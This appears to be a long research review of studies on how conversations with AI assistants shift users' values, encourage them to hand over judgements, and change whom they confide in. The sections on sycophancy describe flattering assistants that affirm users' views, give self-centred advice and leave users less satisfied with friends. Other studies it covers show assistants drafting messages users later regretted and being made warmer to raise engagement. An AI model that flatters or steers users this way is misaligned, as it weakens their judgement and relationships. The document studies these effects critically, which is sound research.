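Three assistants from different companies all pushed people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the assistants share the outlook of rich Western societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. They may be right, but the people who talked to an assistant also spent about four minutes longer on the task and had to put their own thoughts into words. Thinking harder about whether a stranger should take a better job might leave anyone thinking about careers. Comparing them with a group that spent the same amount of time discussing the dilemma with a person, or writing about it alone, would help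 settle this.

A shift that disappears by the next task looks more like a change in attention than in what people want. Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, which still had an effect four weeks later.

### Deciding while the shift lasts

A temporary shift can have permanent consequences if someone makes a decision during it. On an ordinary day, the woman with a job offer far from her ageing father would narrowly decide to stay. But when she talks the offer over with an assistant, success feels a little more important than usual, and she signs the contract that afternoon. Her priorities are back to normal by the next morning, after she has already committed to a job in another city.

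Suppose people's choices depended entirely on their personal-focus scores, and that they would normally split evenly between going and staying. If the scores follow a bell curve, shifts of the size Rahman and colleagues found would raise the share who go from 50% to between 64% and 70%. The real increase would be smaller, because salaries and fathers' health also matter, and people with a clear preference wouldn't change their minds. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so their study doesn't show whether the shift changed any advice.

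Somebody who consults an assistant before every big decision would make each one while her values were temporarily shifted. She could end up with a life built around her career even though her values, measured on an ordinary day, had never changed. Living that life might then change them. The obvious precaution is to wait a day before deciding. A company that asked users about their values at the end of a conversation would have a similar problem, because it would record the shifted answers.

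### What 200 people can show

The immediate shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since all three results remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But all three use the same 50-person control group, so the agreement between the assistants is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

The study is much weaker evidence that nothing lasted. It could reliably detect a difference between two assistants only if it was at least 0.37 points (a *d* of about 0.44), and the final comparisons with the control group were about as precise. The study could easily have missed a lasting shift of *d* = 0.2, a little under half the original one.

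One conversation also can't show what hundreds would do. Suppose each conversation causes a lasting shift of *d* = 0.01 and the shifts add up. After 50 conversations, the total would be 0.5, a medium effect. Detecting the shift from a single conversation would take more than 150,000 people in each group, so a longer trial would be far more practical than a bigger one.

### Do people notice?

The autocomplete experiments are the best evidence that AI can change people without their noticing, though the evidence concerns their attitudes rather than their goals. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

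Some of them may have been right. The half-point shift is an average, so half of the participants could have moved by a whole point while the rest didn't move. A better test would be to ask people in the second experiment to recall their answers from weeks earlier. Anyone who had moved towards the AI's position but remembered always holding it would not have noticed the change.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the influence, but they infer this from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. People can like someone who is obviously trying to change their mind. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the assistants didn't predict whose values shifted, so a company couldn't use satisfaction ratings to find the people affected. But this doesn't show whether those people knew they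 had been influenced. Other research suggests that people are poor judges of AI's influence on them, and Wise and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants often underestimated it.

People can notice an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to change their minds, as Nature Asia points out, and many shifted their views anyway. Warnings may still help in some settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more hopeful result than the autocomplete experiments. Its participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not before talking to a model that tried to change their views. The results may differ because people find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a phrase that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

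### From persuasion to ordinary use

Most of these systems had instructions to push people toward a particular view, so the experiments mainly show what AI can do when someone wants it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and those who hold opposing views.

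On the other hand, people may be less on their guard when they ask an assistant about something else. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The persuasion experiments also used models that are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and that differences in later training could matter more.

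The study by Rahman and colleagues is the closest to ordinary use, because its assistants weren't meant to favour anything. Teng and colleagues found that neutral chats about cats didn't change what people thought of nepotism. Because the two topics are unrelated, this doesn't show that ordinary conversations are harmless.

Ordinary influence may also be harder to measure, because it doesn't have to push everyone the same way. If sycophantic assistants moved half their users five points to the left and the other half five points to the right, the average wouldn't change. Researchers would have to check whether each user had moved further in the direction they already leaned.

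*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a trial that could do this. It would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to six months with no access to a particular assistant, unrestricted access to it, or access to a version instructed to present several perspectives. The trial would measure polarisation and positions on political issues, but the researchers could easily add a values questionnaire. With 200 to 300 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.25, if the control group didn't use other assistants during the trial.

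## Do people let AI judge what matters for them?

Unlike persuasion, delegation starts when a user asks the assistant to judge something for her. What she asked for and what she does with the answer determine whether she has handed over the judgement of what is worth wanting, as in the delegation claim.

The woman with a job offer far from her ageing father could ask for information, such as the cost of flights home, or for options, such as ways to look after a parent from another city. She could also ask for a decision on whether to take the job, or go further and ask for a verdict on whether her career should matter more than he does.

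Someone who asks an AI assistant for a decision may also be asking it, without realising, to judge what matters to them. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job that adds 6 points to her career and takes away 4 points of time with her father. If the two count equally, the job scores 6 − 4 = 2 and she should take it. If time with her father counts double, the job scores 6 − 8 = −2 and she should turn it down. She should take the job only if time with her father counts less than one and a half times as much as her career. If she tells the assistant how much that time counts, it only does the arithmetic, but otherwise its answer depends on a weight she didn't choose.

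### Assistants as oracles

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) call an assistant an oracle when a user treats it as an authority on a subjective personal question. They describe four oracle roles and pair each with a role that leaves the judgement to the user.

| What the user is doing | Request to an oracle | Request that keeps the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Does this text mean she's upset? | What are some ways to read this text? |
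| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How do people work out their fitness goals? |
| Writing to someone | Write a text saying I can't come | Make my draft warmer |

Many oracle requests have little to do with what is worth wanting. Someone who asks whether a friend sounds upset wants to know about the friend, and someone who asks for a text cancelling dinner has already decided to cancel. The question about fitness goals fits the delegation claim best, but it falls in the same category as a request for an evening plan. But Cheng and colleagues count only explicit requests, so they miss people who describe a problem and hope for guidance.

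Asking for a decision is also different from obeying it. Cheng and colleagues point out that people have long used coin flips and tarot cards to find out what they already want. A man who asks whether to quit his job, feels disappointed by a "yes" and stays has learned that he wants to keep it. But an assistant, unlike a coin, gives specific and confident reasons, which may make it harder for him to notice his own reaction.

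### More requests for decisions

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and about 140,000 messages that 52 American users donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. In the public collections, 18% and 38% of the prompts were subjective personal questions. People treated the assistant as an oracle in more than 90% of those questions when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, but in under half when they were choosing what to do.

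The donated messages run from December 2022 to August 2026, and the share of oracle requests rose over that period. Its correlation with time, measured in three-month blocks, was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise. Requests for decisions rose (0.72) and requests for options fell (−0.63). These correlations measure how steady each trend was, so a rise from 20% to 22% could produce the same figure as a rise from 20% to 60%.

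The trend in the larger public collection, which ends in May 2024, is weaker. Requests to interpret people and requests to judge right and wrong both rose as a share of personal questions, but only the first rose clearly as a share of all prompts. The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used an assistant for personal matters, and 52 of those finished.

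People seem to ask an AI assistant for decisions more readily than they ask a person. In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about. Everyone talked to an AI, but some believed it was another participant. Requests for the partner to make the decision, called oracle requests, made up 20% of messages when people knew they were talking to an AI and 11% when they thought it was a person. The AI may have replied differently when it was playing a person, so this belief may not explain the whole gap.

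How often people make oracle requests also depends on how the assistant behaves. In data from a three-week study of 1,015 people, these requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic assistant, 5.5% of messages to one that contradicted its users, and 4.4% of messages to one that did neither.

### What users think they ask for

Before the donors saw an analysis of their messages, they ranked the ways they used AI. As a group, they put asking for decisions fourth, but it was their most common use. They put asking for different perspectives on a judgement second, but it was the second rarest. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent use.

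Two-thirds of participants expressed surprise at the results. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" When the researchers asked participants what one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle, and seven said they wanted to use AI more. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

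Some of these people resemble Frankfurt's smoker, since they ask for decisions and wish they didn't. Cheng and colleagues avoided suggesting any harms, but their tool's labels may have exaggerated this regret. It called the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. The donors had also misjudged how often they asked for decisions, but this doesn't show that their values had changed without their noticing.

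### A week of conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant pressures her to believe that economic needs come first, against her own values, her value judgement is distorted. If she still wants to protect the forest but hurriedly submits a public comment that the assistant wrote and that doesn't reflect her position, her action is distorted.

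A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values would rate as mild, and saying that one trusts only Claude's ethical guidance would rate as severe.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases of value-judgement distortion were about ten times as common. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues suppose for illustration, the rate for value judgements would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day.

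Most of the risk was in conversations about personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Users typically asked for Claude's verdicts and seldom disputed them. But the verdicts were mostly about other people's characters, such as whether a boyfriend was manipulative, or about whether the user had behaved badly. Cases where Claude told people what to prioritise in their relationships are closer to the delegation claim.

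### Approval and regret

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually gone against their values. This is partly true by definition, because the signs included expressions of regret. In about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "It wasn't me."

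In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and no signs of distorted value judgement. They could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, which a person who had fully taken on an assistant's priorities would have no reason to do. Finding no cases is therefore weak evidence that people keep their own priorities, but it also means there is no confirmed example of the delegation claim from the week sampled.

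Cheng and colleagues found a similar conflict between what people like and what they think would help them. They showed 200 people pairs of replies to personal questions. People preferred the reply that gave a verdict, but thought the less directive one would better help them develop their own interpretation.

### Why losing a skill may not matter

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what they care about or to act on it. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, for example, still get where they want to go.

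By this test, Ana could lose her skill at writing letters without being disempowered, as long as the drafts say what she means. The woman with the job offer would be worse off if she lost the ability to work out how much her father matters to her, because she needs it to check any advice she gets. People can also keep a skill but not use it. The woman in the forest example could have written her own comment, but the one sent under her name misrepresented her.

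### What the transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband and leaves that night may produce the same transcript as one who asks the same question and then spends a month talking to her sister.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and a Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that still allows plenty of disagreement on a four-level scale. The findings are unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their rating instructions so others can use them on other assistants. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often use their analyses to answer their own questions. It has let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude data.

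In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain why. The rise began to steepen around the time new Claude models came out, but it was gradual. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing private matters. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have submitted fewer ratings about them, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

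### Do people follow the advice?

People sometimes defer heavily on questions of fact. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants picked a diagnosis and then heard an AI system's opinion. They changed their answer in 46% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1% of those where it agreed. The pattern was different in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments. Their final distance from the recommended portfolio depended almost one for one on their starting distance, which suggests that most hardly moved towards it.

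Personal advice falls in between. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI gave bad reasons for it, which suggests they were still judging the reasons.

Pressing people to decide may backfire. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with an AI or by answering nearly identical questions on a written form. In the larger of its two samples, those who talked to the AI ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. A month later, they were exploring a somewhat wider range of careers.

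The more often the AI demanded a decision, the more doubt people reported at the end. But the AI repeated its demand when people hesitated, so people who were already very doubtful may have received more demands for that reason. The trial therefore doesn't show that the demands caused the doubt, but it also gives no sign that talking to an AI made people settle on a career.

### Liking what you think you chose

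If someone accepts an assistant's recommendation, her preferences might then change to fit it. Psychologists have reported since the 1950s that people rate an option higher after choosing it and rate the rejected one lower, an effect called choice-induced preference change. Voigt (2022) explains in *Where do our preferences come from?* that the dispute is over whether past choices can change preferences without new information about the options.

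The usual experiment has a flaw, which Chen and Risen demonstrated in 2010. People rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about the same, and then rate them all again. Suppose a woman's true rating is 7 for a landscape and 6 for a portrait, but her first ratings are imprecise and she gives both 6.5. She will probably choose the landscape, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 6. Her ratings have moved apart even though choosing changed nothing. Chen and Risen found the same shift when people gave both sets of ratings before they chose.

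Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, got around this with a card trick. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned something odd only at the end. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

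The participants then chose between the same pairs again. They picked their original face 93% of the time if there had been no swap and 57% of the time if there had. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so they picked the face they had rejected more than half the time. A second experiment, with another 40 people, tested whether spending longer looking at the rejected face could explain the change. People who looked at it without being misled kept their first choice more often than people who had been through a swap.

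Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing you chose something changes your preference, whether or not you did choose it. People may infer what they like partly from what they think they did. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues that supports this. Participants thought they were choosing between options flashed too fast to see. They later liked the "chosen" option more, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice.

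If this carries over to AI assistants, an assistant that openly picks someone's holiday might not affect her taste much. One that recommends a holiday and waits for her to click "accept" might affect it more, because she would remember the choice as her own. Asking for approval protects her from holidays she doesn't want, but it could also make her preferences follow the recommendations more closely.

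It is unclear how long such changes last. Johansson and colleagues report that Sharot's group found some changes up to three years later. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, found no difference in liking after two weeks. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* found changes in political preferences a week later, mostly among people who had been free to explain the views they wrongly thought were theirs. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, only 20% of the explanations from people who missed a swap implied a significant change of preference, while 62% kept to the original preference.

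Choice blindness also occurs with text written by AI. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of 200 swaps. But they had no personal stake in the answers, and Wu didn't test what they preferred later. Accepting an assistant's advice is also less drastic than a swap, because the user usually knows what she has accepted.

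A closer test would start with people who like two holidays about equally and have an assistant recommend one at random. Half would decide for themselves whether to accept, and the other half would learn that the assistant had picked for them. A month later, everyone would choose again without the assistant. The researchers would have to count people who turned the recommendation down, to keep the two halves comparable. If the recommended holiday became more popular only among people who decided for themselves, the likely cause would be their belief that they had chosen it. If it became equally popular in both halves, the recommendation itself had probably persuaded people.

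### Doctors and friends

Deferring to someone else is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their own health. This could disempower patients, but a good doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interest, and medical training and ethics are meant to ensure this. The example mainly supports deferring about how to reach a goal, though, because a doctor may know which drug works best, but the patient has to decide whether another year of life is worth the side effects.

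Trusting a close friend's advice is a better example of reasonable deference about what matters. If a friend reminds the woman with the job offer that she was miserable the last time she lived far from home, that is evidence about what she values, and she may be wise to trust it over her excitement about the salary. An assistant with years of stored conversations could perhaps do the same. But it has only what she has told it, and Cheng and colleagues note that language models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to agree with the user. Rahman and colleagues also found that the conversation itself can briefly change a user's priorities. If that happens to her, she has less reason to trust the assistant's judgement.

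*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, found that people who trusted AI more wanted it to do more for them. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether their trust is justified.

Deference can also be temporary. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who used AI to manage their relationships. About half said it had little or no effect on them, and those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time. One donor in Cheng and colleagues' study described asking AI to make decisions during stressful periods, then wanting to figure things out alone again once life returned to normal.

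## Does confiding in AI make people want AI more and other people less?

Someone who has fallen out with her sister may tell an AI assistant about it at midnight, less for a decision or advice than for a sympathetic listener. The assistant supplies something that feels like one for as long as she wants to type. Confiding is therefore the most direct test of the adaptation claim, that people come to want what a tool readily supplies.

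In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

Wanting AI more doesn't have to mean wanting other people less. Someone who gets a dog rarely drops her friends.

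### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked Americans to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, and the pair texted for five minutes. The AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. Shi and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with OpenAI's GPT-4o and then with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

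Afterwards, participants said whom they would like to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices.

Five minutes with an AI seems to have done little to draw people away from each other. Among those who talked to an AI, 67.7% had chosen one beforehand, and that share rose by only 2.4 points. Among those who talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell by 16.7 points, from 62.2%. Most of the gap between the groups afterwards seems to come from people who had wanted an AI, got a stranger and found that they liked talking to them.

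This breakdown is rough because the question changed. The first version offered "another participant" as the person to talk to about the experience people had just described, while the second offered a "human stranger" to talk to about a future one. The new wording could have shifted both groups' answers in the same direction. Only the comparison between the groups is randomised, and it can't show which conversation contributed more to the difference between them.

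Participants' beliefs changed along with their choices. At first, they expected a person to be both more supportive and more judgmental than an AI, and those who expected judgment tended to choose the AI. Those who talked to a stranger for five minutes then rated people 1.2 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI rated it 1.1 points more supportive than they had expected. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, this looks like a change in derived preferences, as when someone comes to prefer a lottery ticket after learning that it will win.

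People rated the AI's empathy above a stranger's only if they had asked for an AI. Those who had wanted a person and got an AI rated it about the same as a stranger, although an automated check found its replies just as empathetic. They were still more likely to choose AI next time than people who had wanted a person and got one.

### A month of ChatGPT

A preference that someone reports straight after a conversation might fade within hours, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face or no preference, and could tick more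 than one.

Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Daily topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI at the end | Chose a person at the start | Chose a person at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
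| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who spent the month on non-personal topics hardly changed their answers, so the shift seems to come from confiding in ChatGPT rather than from using it in general. The fall in the share choosing a person is the more worrying half of the result, because participants could tick both a person and the chatbot. In the open group, though, this fall wasn't significantly larger than in the non-personal group. After a month of personal conversations, 72% still ticked a person.

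That figure is much higher than in the five-minute experiments, probably because this question didn't specify a stranger. People who would rather tell an AI than a stranger about a divorce may still want to tell their best friend first.

The groups also started at different levels, which is odd after random assignment. If they were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 31.6% and 20.2% less than one time in a hundred. Dropout might explain it. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and ended up with 981, and people who dislike telling a chatbot about their lives may have been quicker to quit when they had to do it every day. Those who stayed would then have been unusually open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' first answers, but they couldn't adjust for an openness that those answers didn't capture. (If the high starting figure was just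 luck, it should have drifted down, and it went up.)

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial compares kinds of conversation and can't show how people without an assistant would have answered. Zhao and colleagues come closer to that comparison with a trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks. Shi and colleagues also point out that they relied on self-report, so we don't know whether participants who unticked their friends stopped contacting them.

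### A new taste or a pleasant surprise?

Suppose Nadia scores a conversation by how much support she expects from it, and adds 2 points if the listener is a person, because she wants somebody to know what happened to her. She expects 5 points of support from her sister and 4 from an AI, so she chooses her sister, who scores 7 to the AI's 4.

After a month of confiding in an AI, she might find that it gives her 8 points of support. She would then choose it over a human listener by 8 to 7, with 2 of the human's 7 points still coming from her preference for a person. Or she might find that the AI gives her 6 points of support, and also stop caring whether the listener is a person. She would then choose the AI by 6 to 5. Her survey answer is the same in both cases, but confiding in AI has changed what she wants only in the second.

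We could tell the two cases apart by asking her about a listener she hasn't tried. If she were offered a counsellor she expected to be exactly as supportive as the AI, she would pick the counsellor by 10 to 8 in the first case and have no preference in the second.

People seem to value a listener more when they believe it is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that the AI had an advantage only when it was labeled as human. The label might matter because people want a person to know them, or because they assume that an AI's sympathy is automatic and therefore uninformative. None of the trials of confiding measured whether this preference for a human listener weakens as people use AI more. Researchers could test this by showing people identical replies, labeled as human or AI, before and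 after a month of personal conversations with an AI.

The evidence from Shi and colleagues fits the pleasant-surprise explanation better. Participants' beliefs about the AI changed sharply in five minutes, and the month-long shift appeared among people who had the chance to find out what confiding in ChatGPT was like. About half of the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but they may never have discussed personal matters such as their marriages with it.

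Timing could help distinguish these explanations, as it could with Ana's letters. A surprise should change Nadia's choice within the first few conversations, whereas a taste that grows with use would keep changing it. Shi and colleagues report results only from the start and end of the month, so their trial can't show which happened.

### Wanting something more and liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still feel driven to play a slot machine she stopped enjoying years ago. If people come to want an AI more while liking it less, finding it better than they expected can't fully explain why.

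Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trial with the 2,028 British adults they had surveyed. For four weeks, participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed government policy. The researchers also varied the AI's warmth across five levels.

Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and some patterns in those numbers go with particular styles of reply. They identified a pattern that went with building a relationship, such as joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They then made five versions, from warmest to coldest, by adding the whole pattern while the model was writing, adding half of it, leaving the numbers alone, subtracting half, and subtracting the whole pattern. Unlike a written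 instruction to be friendly, a steering vector allows fine gradations, and users can't easily override it with their messages.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by between 3 and 4, so boredom with the warm versions explains only about half of the change.

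People who had talked to the warm versions nevertheless ended the month more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, by 5.8 points out of 100. They also felt sadder when conversations ended. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the four weeks, and faster with the warmer versions.

These results suggest that liking and wanting diverged, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The warm versions were still more engaging in the last week, so the people who wanted AI companionship more were, on the whole, also enjoying it more. The trial also compared warm AI with cold AI, so some of the 5.8 points could come from cold versions putting people off AI companionship.

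A second trial supports the view that repetition matters. Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people a single conversation with a warm or a cold version of an AI. A month later, which version they had talked to made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. This is also a reason to doubt that the five-minute effect in the experiments by Shi and colleagues would last.

### The 23%

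Kirk and colleagues traced each trial participant's scores over the month and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of people and fell together in 18%. The remaining 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less or no more than before.

On its own, the 23% shows very little. If both scores had moved up or down at random, independently of each other, about a quarter of people would still be in that group. The measure of wanting, how sad people felt when conversations ended, is also debatable. That sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so it may have been the ordinary sadness people feel when something pleasant ends.

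Comparing the groups is more informative, because random drift should affect them all alike. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who got a warm version than among those who got a cold one, or roughly one extra person in every 23. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

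In a test that didn't rely on ratings, the researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to do so as people who had had only one conversation, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. The warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. People may say goodbye out of politeness as much as attachment.

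Changed beliefs could also explain part of the wish for AI companionship. People who had used the warm versions saw their AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14 points out of 100. Their belief that AI systems are conscious also rose, by 5 points compared with the cold group's, while a single conversation had no such effect. Someone who comes to believe an AI is conscious has a new reason to want its company, even if what she wants from a companion hasn't changed.

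The researchers detected no improvement in people's wellbeing from four weeks of conversations. Warm versions slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit also faded over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups were about equally anxious, depressed, lonely and connected to others. People who had discussed their emotions were in very slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have lacked a benefit that the policy conversations provided, rather than directly harming people, because the policy group seemed to do better than people who had only one conversation.

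The equal scores for loneliness and social connection are weak evidence against the idea that the warm versions made people want to see their friends less. A month may be too short for such an effect to show, and the questionnaires didn't ask whom people wanted to see.

Attachment and interest in future companionship peaked with the second-warmest version, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 falls between the middle version and the second-warmest. A company that trains its assistant on people's first impressions will tend to make it warmer than those people would choose after a month.

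### Three weeks of flattery

Shi and colleagues found that people whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end of the month. But people who enjoy confiding in an AI probably get more validation from it, because they tell it more about their feelings.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, solved this problem by randomly assigning how much validation people received. In their main trial, they split 1,364 American adults into four groups. The first talked to a flattering AI that affirmed their views, the second to a neutral one that gave several perspectives, and the third to one that challenged them. The fourth had no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting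 sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to close friends and family, on a seven-point scale. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). By the end, they were nearly as inclined to turn to the flattering AI as to close friends and family.

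A smaller gap could mean that people wanted the AI more, wanted their friends less, or both. Most of the other evidence suggests that they wanted the AI more. People in the flattering group felt more understood by the AI than the neutral group did, and increasingly so, but they felt about as understood by other people and spent as much time with them. The smaller gap appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick judgment about a pleasant product than a taste that grows with use.

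Participants in the flattering group were less satisfied with their social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues argue that being understood without effort raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Suppose Nadia's sister has always answered her complaints with "Well, what did you say to him?" After three weeks of hearing from the AI that her feelings make perfect sense, Nadia may find the question more annoying than she used to.

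If that is right, it is the best evidence in these trials for the adaptation claim, because Nadia has come to want from her sister what the AI supplies. A smaller experiment by the same researchers offers some support. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26).

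But people's social lives may actually have become slightly worse. The flattering AI gave more self-centred advice than the other versions, and people who got it were more inclined to follow it. Someone who refuses to help a friend move house, on the advice of an AI that agrees with her, may enjoy her weekend less even if her standards haven't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the drop in satisfaction was associated with a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by others. They didn't randomise that gap, though, so it may not have caused the drop. They had also labelled satisfaction an exploratory measure before the trial, so the result needs repeating.

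The group with no AI answered only the first and last surveys, while the questions about seeking advice and social satisfaction were asked every week. The trial therefore shows the effect of adding flattery to an AI, but it provides little evidence about whether people with a neutral AI would have been happier with their friends if they had had no AI.

### Most people pick the flatterer

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, without labels and in random order, and choose which one to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

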